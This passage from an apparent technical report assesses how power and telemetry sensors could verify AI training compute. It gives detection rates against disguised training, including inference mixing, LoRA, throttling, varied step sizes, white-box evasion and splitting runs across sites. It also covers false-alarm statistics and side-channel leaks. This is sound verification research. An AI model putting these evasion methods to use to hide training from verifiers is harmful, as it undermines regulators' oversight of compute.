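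The meter must take at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Two are enough only because the simulated meter has no anti-aliasing filter, so cadences above 1 Hz reappear at lower frequencies that the tracker still searches. A meter with a sharp anti-aliasing filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range.

Some real training runs have steps that are too long for the tracker as tested. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives step times of one to ten seconds, and steps longer than about 3.3 seconds have a cadence below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. Sharp drops in power also create weaker signals at multiples of the cadence. Some of those would fall within the tracker's range, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test whether these signals are strong enough to detect. They suggest the verifier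 could search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

All of these detection rates come from simulated data. Published measurements support the training model in outline, but nobody has checked the inference model against real power records. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* could help, because it provides public power records of H100s during training, fine-tuning and inference. Its ten readings a second are enough for the tracker, although the H100's built-in sensor measures power for only a quarter of each interval.

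### What a sensor in the package could add

| Method | Readings per second | What a security die could supply (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Counters | 1 | Power and temperature, plus PCI Express traffic if it is on the data path |
| Cable probe | 38,000 | The same kind of signal, from a shunt or a regulator coil |
| Facility tracker | 2 | The step cadence of one accelerator |

A shunt or regulator coil would be fast enough for all three methods, but the volume of data might be an obstacle. At 38,000 two-byte samples a second, each package would produce 6.6 GB a day. The security die could reduce this to about 1 MB a day by calculating 30 two-byte features for every five-second window, but it would need enough processing power to do so, and the parties would have to agree on the features in advance.

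A security die could also cover a wider range of frequencies than the sensors in any of the three studies. The cable probe showed the repetition of the steps only indirectly, through changes in the strength of faster signals. The facility meter is far too slow to show a 50-millisecond dip. A shunt in the package could record both the rhythm of the steps and the optimizer update within each one, and requiring both makes it harder to mistake other work for training. No published study has tested this combination.

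The counter results apply less well to a security die. Processor activity and memory in use come from the compute die, which the verifier does not trust, and the 98.2% accuracy is for all nine readings together. A security die with only power, temperature and traffic readings might be less accurate.

Training steps produce only a faint rhythm in the power record of a lone A100, about 0.4% of its power. But in a cluster, each accelerator pauses during the gradient exchange, so a sensor in its package should record a much larger swing, about 30% by Ko and Zhu's figures, or less if the operator overlaps communication with computation. Training is therefore probably easiest to identify with a security die in large runs, which also matter most to a regulator.

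### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not closely follow the regular training cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update described so far, because most of the work is generating text. A language model generates responses, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use this method to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

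In the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model, separate groups of H100s handled generation and training. Morrison and colleagues give these figures:

| | Generating responses | Updating the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 68,500 | 27,400 |
| Power per GPU | About 600 W (estimated) | 130 to 220 W |
| Data-centre energy | 85,817 kWh | 12,148 kWh |

They describe the generating side as functionally identical to large-scale inference. The GPUs on the training side were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for responses from the generating side. A verifier who classified each package separately would probably label most of this training run as inference and much of the rest as idle.

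The error would also affect the count of operations. The European Commission includes the generation of synthetic training data in a model's training compute, and the responses generated during reinforcement learning arguably serve the same purpose. If the verifier counted only the packages that looked like training, it would leave out 88% of the energy in the table.

Operators can arrange the work in several ways. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) describe three that they tested at NVIDIA on H100 and GB200 systems. *CTRL* (2026) presents a fourth, which runs both kinds of work on the same GPU at once. The entries in the right-hand column are inferred.

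| Arrangement | What a sensor in one package would probably record |
|---|---|
| The same GPUs alternate between generation and training | Long periods like inference, then a burst of training |
| Two groups of GPUs take turns | Either generation or training, with idle time between |
| Two groups work at the same time | Almost continuous generation, or training with shorter waits |
| Both kinds of work share each GPU | A mixture of the two |

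Updates are also infrequent and irregular. The reasoning model's responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a response of that length would take over three minutes to generate, so updates could be minutes apart. That rate is far below the tracker's lowest frequency, and the gap between updates is longer than the windows that the other two classifiers used. One long response can delay a whole batch, and Sharma and colleagues found that the time and energy per update varied even when the settings stayed the same, because the responses varied in length.

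Energy-saving methods would change the signature further. Sharma and colleagues built a controller that sets separate clock speeds for generation and training. In some of their earlier tests with fixed clocks, they slowed the training GPUs from about 1,980 MHz to 810 MHz. This saved around 20% of the energy per token and reduced overall speed by less than 2%, because those GPUs would otherwise have been waiting. In the power record, short bursts of training would become longer and weaker. An honest operator might do this just to lower its electricity bill, and a classifier fitted to older recordings might then fail.

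None of the three detection studies included reinforcement learning. A verifier would probably do better to assess connected accelerators as a group, since optimizer updates on a few would show that the rest were also being used for training. Network traffic would help too, because every update sends new weights to the GPUs that generate outputs, while an ordinary inference server rarely reloads its model.

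### Inference with a regular rhythm

Inference can also be misclassified as training. If a company uses a model to process millions of documents overnight in equal-sized batches, the accelerators can repeat nearly the same forward pass for hours. Servers that handle only prefill may do the same under constant load. In both cases, power could rise and fall as regularly as it does in training.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated inference whose power rose and fell by 50%, 0.9 times a second. They tested the three classifiers that had also mistaken a power controller's oscillation for training. These classifiers use more information than the tracker, including the shape of each cycle, and had separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly. But they labelled all 200 records of the simulated inference as training, and did the same with a non-AI program that repeated at a similar rate.

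Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings suggest that faster measurements can resolve much of this confusion. Their batch inference runs repeated the same forward pass in a loop, but their classifier still separated the three types of work with 97% accuracy, probably because batch inference has no optimizer update. A security die that sampled tens of thousands of times a second should be able to use the same difference, at least for models that fit on one accelerator. When several accelerators share a model, they also pause to exchange results during inference, and those pauses might resemble the dip from an update. The H200 recordings came from a single card, so they can't show whether this happens.

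Kimpson and colleagues point out that a program could carry out every step of training and then discard the new weights. Its power draw would be identical to that of real training, so a power record could not distinguish the two at any sampling rate.

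## How well detectors hold up when training is disguised

An operator who wants to train a model secretly must make the run's power and activity records look like permitted work. The researchers who built the counter, cable-probe and facility-meter detectors all tested their own detectors against disguised training. Each detector caught most of the disguises but had at least one clear weakness. No published study has tested disguised training against a sensor inside the chip package, so these results apply to a security die only by inference.

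The four broad classes of disguise are mixing training with inference, slowing it down, reshaping the optimizer update, and varying the amount of work in each step. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also mentions splitting a run among several data centres, which none of the three studies tested.

Detection depends heavily on whether the detector was fitted to examples of the disguise. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and refitted their classifier to examples of them, producing 421 disguised runs in 20 families. The classifier recognised every family once it had examples, but a real operator could invent a new disguise. The more informative test leaves one family out of the examples and measures how often the classifier detects it.

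In that test, the classifier's average detection rate was 95.2% across the 18 families that did not rely on knowledge of its internal workings. Including the two families that did, the average was 92.2%. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote this average as 98.2%, but 98.2% was the classifier's accuracy in the main test.) These averages give each family equal weight, whereas an operator would choose the disguise that worked best. The detection rate was below 90% for five families, and the lowest was 43%.

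### Mixing training with inference

An operator can disguise training by mixing it with much more inference, so that most of the record looks like permitted work. When Rahman and Tajdari mixed training with 2 to 20 times as much inference, their classifier detected 87% of the training. The hardest family of disguises to detect, at 43%, combined this mixing with LoRA, which trains a small set of weights and so needs only a very short optimizer update. The 43% rate also reflects the evader's knowledge of the classifier.

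Gargiulo and Kulp found a similar weakness with a cable probe. They made 680 recordings of four disguises on 17 models. The detection ranges in the table are 95% intervals across the models, and the last column shows the range for the four models with published speeds. In each row, the hardened detector had examples of the other three disguises but not of the one being tested.

| Disguise | Detector with no disguised examples | Hardened detector | Training speed lost |
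|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer update split into parts | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Full training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The classifier often missed the mixed LoRA because it calculated its features over the whole five-second recording, and the update took up only about 1% of that. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update itself. It measures how far the signal drops at its quietest point:

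depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median)

The rule labels a recording as training if the dip is deep enough and more than half of the signal during the dip is below 10 kHz. An idle or throttled GPU also produces dips, but with more high-frequency noise. The hardened detector required a depth of at least 0.32, and a typical dip in the mixed LoRA recordings was about 0.68. With this rule, detection rose to 98–100%.

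That result is less reliable than it looks, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after seeing the disguise and did not test it against an operator who knew about the rule. They also set the threshold so that the rule would add no false alarms on their own recordings. When they set it on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule raised the false alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the detector and 2.5 for another.

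The weakness is a greater threat to a ban on modifying models than to a limit on large training runs, because developers normally use LoRA to adapt an existing model, and Gargiulo and Kulp note that LoRA restricts what training can change.

A newer test from November 2026 had better results. Kimpson's check against recordings of declared work flagged at least 99.9% of windows in each of five groups of disguises. In one group, training ran alongside inference, using the capacity that inference left spare. In another, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes within declared inference. The check detected all 188 complete episodes, typically within 3 seconds.

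However, Kimpson used a model with only 168 million weights, did not test LoRA mixed with inference, and did not tune the disguises to the detector. The margin was also thin. The hidden run most similar to declared work never scored below 0.658, while the alarm threshold was 0.629 and could have been as high as 0.641 with a different sample of the calibration data.

The simulated facility meter also seemed to work well when workloads were mixed. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main training run to as little as 20% of the AI workload's peak power, and their tracker still detected every run. But the remaining power went to smaller training and fine-tuning runs, so this result is only weak evidence about detecting training hidden among inference.

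### Slowing training down

Slower training draws less power and leaves a weaker pattern. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, among disguises that needed no knowledge of the classifier, training that kept the GPU lightly loaded was the hardest to detect, with a detection rate of 59%. Adding idle time was much less effective, with an average detection rate of 98% across 11 versions that left the GPU idle up to 95% of the time. Training with 95% idle time would take about 20 times as long.

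Pauses slowed training considerably and hid little of it from the facility tracker. Kimpson and colleagues inserted pauses of varying length between steps, which hid at most 24% of five-minute windows and made training take 159% longer per token. Longer pauses raised the extra time to 375% but hid only 12% of windows. Five of their eight strategies, including smoother changes in power between phases, did not hide a run from the tracker at any setting.

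Some disguises leave traces outside the accelerator. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power at the wall during 49 workloads. The computer drew 68 to 80 W more than the reported GPU power during ordinary AI and scientific work. The gap was 180 to 230 W with four of the disguises because they kept the main processor busy. A security die in the accelerator's package would not register that power, so a verifier would also need a server or rack meter to detect it.

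### Varying the work in each step

Training normally processes a fixed number of small batches before each update. If that number varies greatly, the regular cadence disappears, but the accelerators lose no time because they never pause. This was the only strategy that hid more than a quarter of windows from the facility tracker. Kimpson and colleagues tested two extreme versions:

| | Average step about three times as large | Average step unchanged |
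|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Extra computation to reach the same result | 267% | 93% |
| Runs caught within one hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |

The cost comes from less efficient learning. A larger step gives a better estimate of how to change the weights, but with diminishing returns. In a standard model of this effect, a step that averages B small batches makes B/(B + B_noise) of the progress of an ideal step, where B_noise depends on how much the gradients differ between batches. Kimpson and colleagues measured a B_noise of about 14 in their test model:

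- A step of 8 batches makes 8/22 = 0.36 of the ideal progress.
- A step of 64 batches makes 64/78 = 0.82 of the ideal progress.

The larger step takes eight times the work for 2.3 times the progress. Very small steps are efficient, but they do not make up for the waste in the large ones.

It is unclear whether the overhead would be similar for a frontier model, because the figures come from a language model with 30 million weights and the formula does not fully explain them. The formula predicts an overhead of 163% for the version with larger steps, but the measured overhead was 267%. For the version with an unchanged average, it predicts about 25%, but the measured overhead was 93%. Retuning the training settings lowered the 93% to 81%, so poor settings explain only a small part of that gap.

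A security die might be less vulnerable to this disguise than a facility meter. Varying the work changes when updates happen, but each update should still cause a dip in the accelerator's current, and a detector that looked for the dips would not need them to come at regular intervals. This is an inference, because Gargiulo and Kulp did not include varied work among their disguises.

### Tests on new recordings

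Most of these detection rates come from researchers who tested their own detectors on their own recordings. Kimpson partly repeated the cable-probe study by fitting a similar detector to Gargiulo and Kulp's published data, using a lower sampling rate and 25 features instead of 30. This detector reached 91% accuracy, compared with 97% in the original study.

Kimpson then applied the detector to new recordings from an H200. A version fitted without disguised examples missed every window of one run in which training and inference shared the GPU. A hardened version, fitted with disguised examples, caught that run and two similar ones, but it also labelled all of the genuine prefill as training. A verifier would therefore have to retest the false-alarm rate on every kind of declared work each time it hardened the detector.

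Other recent work does not yet show how well detectors resist disguise. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports that a detector fitted only to Llama training runs also recognised Qwen training runs, but the reported tests do not include disguised training. Rahman's next project, described on the funding platform Manifund, will add physical sensors because an operator could fake the GPU's own readings. The equipment list includes six consumer GPUs, a current probe, a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors. The project page gives no results.

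### Evidence over a long run

A large training run lasts for weeks or months, so a verifier can combine many weak observations. It cannot rely on the first alarm alone, because even an honest facility would trigger about three false alarms a day.

Kimpson and colleagues use a running total that starts at 1. After each window, the test does the following:

1. Calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated honest windows that scored at least as high as this one.
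2. Multiply the total by 1/(2√p).
3. Report training if the total has passed 1,000.

A window with a p of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, so five such windows in a row would be enough to raise an alarm. A more ordinary window, with a p of 0.5, multiplies it by 0.71.

For an honest facility, the multiplier averages 1, so the total behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 coin has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 coins. The false-alarm rate for the whole run is therefore at most 0.1%, no matter when the verifier stops. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work, which is consistent with that limit.

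The same arithmetic explains why some disguised runs escape detection. Any window with a p above 0.25 shrinks the total, and in an honest facility the total typically falls by about 18% per window. The test catches a disguised run only if the run produces enough unusual windows to outweigh this decline. When the average step size was unchanged, the tracker flagged only 1% to 7% of windows in runs with a cadence between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz. Of the 200 simulated runs, 26 (13%) were still undetected at the end of the day. For 25 of those, the total did not tend to grow, so running the test longer would not have caught them.

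Counting flags over many windows might eventually catch some disguised runs. A 30-day month contains 8,640 five-minute windows. If the tracker flags 1% of honest windows and 2% of disguised ones, the verifier would expect about 86 flags from an honest facility and 173 from a disguised run. Chance would typically change the honest count by only about 9. But the verifier would need to know the honest rate very accurately, and a gradual change in the facility's ordinary work could double that rate.

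A security die could keep a similar running total for its own package. It would need a large set of honest recordings for comparison, and the guarantee would fail if one unusual but permitted workload produced high scores for hours.

### When the operator knows the detector

In the fifth round of Rahman and Tajdari's study, the evader could examine the previous round's classifier and design disguises around it. Rahman and Tajdari call this white-box evasion a "disaster scenario", equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. The best disguises escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After the researchers refitted the classifier to other white-box disguises, it detected 87% of unseen disguises that used full training and 43% of those that used LoRA.

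That description suits a cloud provider watching its customers or a regulator watching domestic companies, because either could keep its classifier secret and change it without notice. It does not suit an agreement between rival states, because both would have the detector before monitoring began, without needing to steal it. Neither would accept a detector it could not inspect, since the other side could have designed it to report false violations or collect secrets.

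The detector would be hard to keep secret. Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier, and Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, as have Kimpson and colleagues, so an operator could build a similar detector and test against it. A security die is meant to be open to inspection by all parties, so white-box evasion, in which the operator knows how the detector works, should be the normal assumption. Kimpson and colleagues already assume that the operator knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification, although they tried only a limited set of disguises. An operator with that knowledge could simulate a run beforehand and learn whether it would be among the 13% that escape detection, rather than having to accept a 13% chance of success.

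The verifier can also adapt, as Rahman and Tajdari point out. Their classifier caught every white-box disguise after it was trained on examples. But a verifier gets examples only if it discovers a disguise or invents the same one. Both states might also have to approve each new version of the detector, while the operator could change its software much faster.

One possible compromise is to publish the detector but keep the measurement schedule secret. If the verifier chose at random which packages and periods to analyse and where each window begins, the operator could not arrange its training around known gaps or window boundaries. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) gives a formula for random hardware inspections that also applies here. If each check has a probability p of finding a violation, n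 independent checks have a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of finding at least one. At the 43% detection rate for white-box LoRA, ten independent checks would detect it at least once 99.6% of the time.

That calculation depends heavily on each window giving an independent chance of detection. If a disguise works because of the model's size or cadence, it may defeat the detector in every window, and a secret schedule would not help. Random timing protects against an operator who trains only when nobody is looking. To catch one whose training always looks permitted, the verifier needs different kinds of measurement, such as power, data traffic and a comparison with declared work, because a disguise that defeats one may still fail against another.

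### Whom the cost would deter

Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguising a frontier training run would be uneconomic. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising training cut its speed by 28% to 69%, so a run that normally takes 100 days would take about 139 to 326 days on the same hardware. Varying the work enough to hide from the facility tracker would extend it to 193 or 367 days. The operator could avoid the delay by using more accelerators, but would then have more packages to hide.

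The expense and delay of disguising training would probably deter a company that mainly faces disclosure duties, as under the European and Californian laws. Reporting a model is much cheaper than doubling or tripling the cost of training it, and a delay of several months could leave the company behind its competitors. A company that faced a complete ban could not train the model legally by reporting it, so the expense and delay would deter it less.

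The disguises that worked best against the cable probe and the facility tracker made training take less than four times as long. States may be willing to accept a much larger slowdown. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on defeating verification. They suggest that verification should make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long.

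The cost is also a weak deterrent for small projects, since a small training bill may still be small when tripled. The measured losses may overstate what the operator gives up, because Gargiulo and Kulp treated the inference in their mixed workloads as a decoy with no value. An operator with paying customers for that inference would recover part of the cost.

For many states, the risk of discovery may matter more than the price of disguising training. MIRI assumes a "covert adversary", which cheats only if it is unlikely to be caught and loses if the verifier catches it once. Even imperfect detection could deter such a state, particularly since most disguises lengthen the run and give the verifier more time to notice. Detection would not deter a state that was ready to abandon the agreement once its model was finished.

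### False alarms among 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 honest accelerators with a detector that raises a false alarm in 1% of windows. Each round of windows would produce 1,000 false alarms, and the daily total would depend on the length of the window:

| Window length | Windows per accelerator per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17,280 | 17.3 million |
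| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 2.9 million |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 288,000 |

Inspectors could not investigate even the smallest of these totals. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when at least three out of five windows are flagged, and it raised only one in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of it idle time. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would still produce more than 11,000 alarms an hour.

Keeping a running total for each accelerator would greatly reduce the burden of false alarms. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, the test would eventually flag at most about 100 of the 100,000 honest accelerators. Raising the threshold to 10 million would leave at most a 1% chance of a false alarm anywhere in the fleet. The higher threshold would delay alarms modestly, from 5 windows to 11 if each suspicious window multiplied the total by 5.

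These figures assume that each honest accelerator's windows are independent. If a permitted job repeatedly looked like training, its total would pass 10 million in less than an hour. Thousands of accelerators might run that job at once and all raise the same false alarm.

The verifier therefore needs to correlate reports from accelerators that work together. Doing so can also reveal training that is hidden too well to detect on any single accelerator. Suppose 1,000 accelerators train one model, disguised well enough that the detector flags only 5% of their windows, or about 50 per round. Among 1,000 unrelated honest accelerators, the expected count would be 10 flags per round, with a standard deviation of about 3. A count of 50 would be almost 13 standard deviations above that, too many to explain by chance.

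But if the honest accelerators share a workload, their errors are not independent. Even a correlation of 0.05 between each pair would raise the standard deviation of the count from about 3 to 22. A count of 50 would then be less than two standard deviations above the mean, so an honest group could easily reach it. To interpret the count, the verifier has to know which accelerators shared a job and how that kind of job normally scores, and operators may regard both as trade secrets.

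## Combining reports from many packages without exposing secrets

To compare a large training run with a legal threshold, a verifier must identify which of thousands of packages took part and add up their operations. The operator will want assurance that the reports do not reveal its models or its customers' data. No known published study has combined reports from sensors inside accelerator packages. The evidence comes from simulated power meters, measurements on servers and single accelerators, and proposals for what cloud companies could record.

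### What each die would report

Each die could send a short report at fixed intervals, such as every five minutes. The sizes in this table are illustrative.

| Content | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Package identifier and report number | 16 bytes | Identifying the package and any missing reports |
| Time stamp | 8 bytes | Lining up reports from different packages |
| Running energy total | 8 bytes | Estimating operations |
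| Class score | 2 bytes | Judging how closely the activity resembles training |
| Cadence | 2 bytes | Matching packages that work in step |
| Digital signature | 64 bytes | Proving which die sent the report and that nobody altered it |

At 100 bytes per report, a package would send 29 kilobytes a day, compared with 6.6 gigabytes if it sent raw current samples taken 38,000 times a second. A fleet of 100,000 packages would send about 2.9 gigabytes of reports a day.

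A signature on a report does not prove that its contents are correct. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their counter-based classifier would need. Software must not be able to alter the readings before they reach the classifier. The signed reports must include safeguards against replaying old ones. The monitor must also check at start-up that its own program is genuine, or an operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference. A security die with its own sensors and processor might provide these protections more easily than the accelerator could, but nobody has built one to test this.

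### Matching reports from the same run

Accelerators that train a model in lockstep use power in the same rhythm. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows this in eight servers training a Llama model with 70 billion weights, where power dropped at regular intervals on all eight. A verifier could therefore group packages by the rhythm of their power use.

One cadence reading would not be enough to tell jobs apart. The facility tracker distinguishes 23 frequencies, so if 1,000 unrelated jobs were spread evenly among them, about 43 would share each one. Changes in cadence over time are more distinctive. An overheating GPU slows every accelerator in its own run but not those in other runs, so a day of readings should separate many jobs that look alike at any one moment.

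Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, developed a related method for electricity grids. It removes the slow trend from each site's power, calculates how the remaining fluctuations correlate over 30 seconds, and finds the share of the variation that a single common pattern explains. If every pair of N sites has the same correlation ρ, that share is:

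synchronization index = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The index is 1/N for unrelated sites and 1 for perfectly correlated sites. The same calculation gives each site's contribution to the common pattern, which helps identify the sites involved.

The method performed poorly in a simulation of three data centres. It detected 52% of the windows with synchronized activity and raised false alarms in 20.8% of the others. A cooling cycle common to all three sites raised the index from 0.33 to about 0.52 even in normal operation. The researchers also labelled the windows using correlations from the same data, so the test partly compared the method with itself.

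The index might work better with many packages. For 1,000 packages with a correlation of only 0.05, it would be 0.051, about 51 times its value for unrelated packages. But with only 30 readings, chance correlations would raise the index to about 0.046 even for unrelated packages, so the verifier would need thousands of readings to tell the two cases apart. Each die would then have to send a power reading about every second instead of every five minutes, which would expose more about the operator's work.

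Matching rhythms do not prove that two packages belong to the same run. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) models separate jobs that share a limit on total power. The limit slows a job only while it is computing, so each job's timing depends on the others', and similar jobs may synchronize. A verifier could mistake these jobs for one run. A verifier could also mistake one reinforcement learning run for two, because the accelerators that generate text have a different rhythm from those that update the model.

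Traffic counts could help with both problems. If the security dies at both ends of a link each count the bytes it carries, their totals should agree, and the links in use would show which packages work together. Data that leaves one package but never reaches another monitored package would suggest that some equipment lacks a die. Some network switches add gradients together in transit, so the verifier would have to allow for totals that legitimately differ. This method, too, is an inference and is untested.

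### Which errors average out

How far errors cancel in a fleet's total depends on how strongly they are correlated. If each package's energy reading has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two packages have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the combined total, as a fraction, is:

combined error = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With a 5% error on each package, this gives:

| Packages | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.05 | Same error on every package |
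|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.016% | 1.1% | 5% |

Calibration can turn independent differences between accelerators into a common error. Suppose energy per operation typically varies by 1% from one accelerator to another. If the verifier measures four of them and applies the average to the whole fleet, every package's estimate shares an error of about 0.5%. Measuring 100 accelerators would reduce this to 0.1%.

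Averaging reports across packages does not protect against an operator that hides the same share of work on every accelerator. The operator can choose low-energy data on all of them at once, so the ambiguity in energy per operation does not average out. It would also have a reason to treat all packages alike, because if it hid work on only some of them, the verifier could compare those with others that declared the same job.

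A cadence is easier to detect across many packages, because synchronized power swings grow faster than unrelated fluctuations as packages are added. Kimpson and colleagues expect this to hold for both independent inference servers and power controllers. If training changes each package's power by 2 W and unrelated fluctuations are typically 20 W per package, the combined training swing equals the combined fluctuations across 100 packages and is ten times larger across 10,000.

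The swings add up fully only if the clocks on the dies agree. At one training step per second, the combined swing would keep 82% of its size with typical clock errors of 0.1 seconds, 29% with errors of 0.25 seconds, and less than 1% with errors of half a second. A crystal clock that drifts by ten parts per million is off by 0.1 seconds in under three hours, so the dies would need regular corrections from a time source that the verifier trusts.

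An operator could run two groups of accelerators half a step apart, so that their power swings partly cancel at the facility meter. A verifier with a power record from each package, rather than only the meter's total, could realign the swings by shifting one group's records by half a step before adding them.

### A year on 100,000 A100s

Even a small hidden share can exceed a legal threshold on a large fleet. At the A100's 16-bit peak, 100,000 of them could execute this many operations in a year:

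312 × 10^12 per second × 100,000 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.8 × 10^26

The next table multiplies this capacity by figures for hidden work on one A100.

| Basis for the hidden share | Share of capacity | Hidden operations | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with every restriction except a direct overhead reading | 0.059 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 5.8 times | 0.58 times |
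| Matched-energy test | 0.41 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 40 times | 4.0 times |
| Formula with only the number format confirmed | 1.16 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 114 times | 11 times |

To rule out 10^25 hidden operations on this fleet, the verifier would need to limit hidden work to about 1% of capacity. A limit of about 10% would be enough to rule out 10^26. If 5.9% of capacity could be hidden, about 17,000 A100s could hide 10^25 operations in a year.

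These totals are scaled up from the single-accelerator results of Kimpson and colleagues, and no bound for many accelerators exists. Requiring a separate declaration for each package would give the operator less freedom to spread declared work across the fleet.

The 0.41 is also not a forecast of secret training. If we instead use the share of about 0.09 estimated earlier for transformer work, this fleet could hide 8.9 × 10^25 operations. In all these cases, much of the hidden work uses 8-bit integers, which may not count toward the European threshold.

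Ordinary errors also matter at this scale. If the fleet ran openly at 40% of peak, it would execute 3.9 × 10^26 operations, so a 2.5% calibration error shared by every die would be as large as the European threshold. If every die stopped measuring for 1% of the year, the fleet could execute another 10^25 operations during the gaps. With a running energy total, the report after a lost message includes the missing energy, but the total omits any energy used while the sensor was off.

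### Splitting a run across sites and owners

A developer could try to keep each part of a run below the threshold. It might train for a while with one cloud company and continue with another, or use several companies at once. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. They propose that cloud companies detect it as follows:

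1. Flag a job as possible training if its operations, operation rate or traffic between machines exceeds a limit. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24 for each job.
2. Add up each customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another.
3. Add up flagged jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. Combine the two totals, and inspect the customer if any total or average rate is too high.

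The proposal assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that they verify their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also says that detection is difficult unless companies share information, and warns that work on identity checks and monitoring is progressing too slowly.

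Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can only add activity, so it cannot bring a job that exceeds the limits below them. This is true of the actual number of operations, but an operator can lower an energy-based estimate by choosing low-energy operations. Some training methods can also reduce traffic. Seferis and Fist expected detection to still work after a 1,000-fold reduction and recognised that near-zero communication would defeat the method. The Covenant-72B run has since reduced communication about 4,400-fold.

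The method also depends on classifying each machine's work. Its limits are deliberately broad, so a large chatbot service could exceed them too, and the verifier would then have to separate inference from training. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defence fails if customers can disguise training from the company hosting it. The method could also miss very small jobs. A thousand jobs of 10^23 operations add up to 10^26, but the first step would flag none of them if each had a low operation rate and little traffic. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists classification that withstands this kind of splitting as an unsolved problem.

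Rahman (2026) simulated such a run in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* With 34 sites of 16 NVIDIA GH200s each, a developer could do the equivalent of 10^25 operations of ordinary training within about two years, using $31 million of hardware. Each site would need less than 40 megabits a second, below the average upload speed of a US household. Rahman therefore expects traffic monitoring to be ineffective and recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, and limiting the memory and computing power of unregistered sites. The simulation's exact costs are uncertain because it extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 groups of accelerators and models of up to 16 billion weights.

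Security dies would make splitting a training run across small sites riskier, because accelerators at those sites would report too. Splitting is also inefficient, so there would be more training to detect. By Rahman's figures, the 544 GH200s would have to execute about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to match 10^25 in a single data centre. But accelerators without security dies would still go unreported. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the cheapest configuration in the simulation used 31,250 A100s, and nobody can add a security die to an existing A100 package.

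Even with complete reports, the verifier would have to decide which jobs belong together. Scher and Thiergart recommend assuming that apparently unrelated jobs may all serve one actor. A verifier could do this by adding all training into one total unless operators showed that the runs were separate. This rule would burden honest companies. A company that trained 20 independent models with 10^24 operations each would appear to have used twice as many operations as the European threshold.

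### What detailed records reveal

The patterns that identify training can also expose trade secrets. Rahman and Tajdari describe an early result from 2022, in which Maia and colleagues used the magnetic field around a GPU's power cables to infer the structure of the neural network it was running. Gargiulo and Kulp cite this study and two from 2026, by Xiao and colleagues and by Horváth and colleagues, as evidence that physical emissions can reveal models' structure and weights.

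Traffic records can also reveal secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite 2020 work that recovered model structure from memory traffic. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies by Ding and colleagues (2025) and by Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) that reconstructed users' text from the experts a mixture-of-experts model had used. This works because the choice of experts depends on the text. Detailed counts of messages between accelerators might expose the same choices, even if the messages are encrypted.

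A rough calculation shows when the layers of a model might become visible in a power record. Take a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights in 32 layers, running on one H200:

- Generating one token: 16 GB ÷ 4.8 TB/s ≈ 3.3 milliseconds, or 0.1 milliseconds per layer
- Forward pass in training, with 4,096 tokens at 500 trillion operations a second: about 130 milliseconds, or 4 milliseconds per layer

A sensor could begin to distinguish layers at two samples per layer, which is about 500 samples a second in training and 20,000 in text generation.

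| Record | What it might reveal | Use in classification |
|---|---|---|
| One energy total every five minutes | Busy and idle periods | Counting operations, but not identifying their type |
| One or two readings a second | Start and end of jobs, and some training steps | Enough for the counter study and the simulated facility meter |
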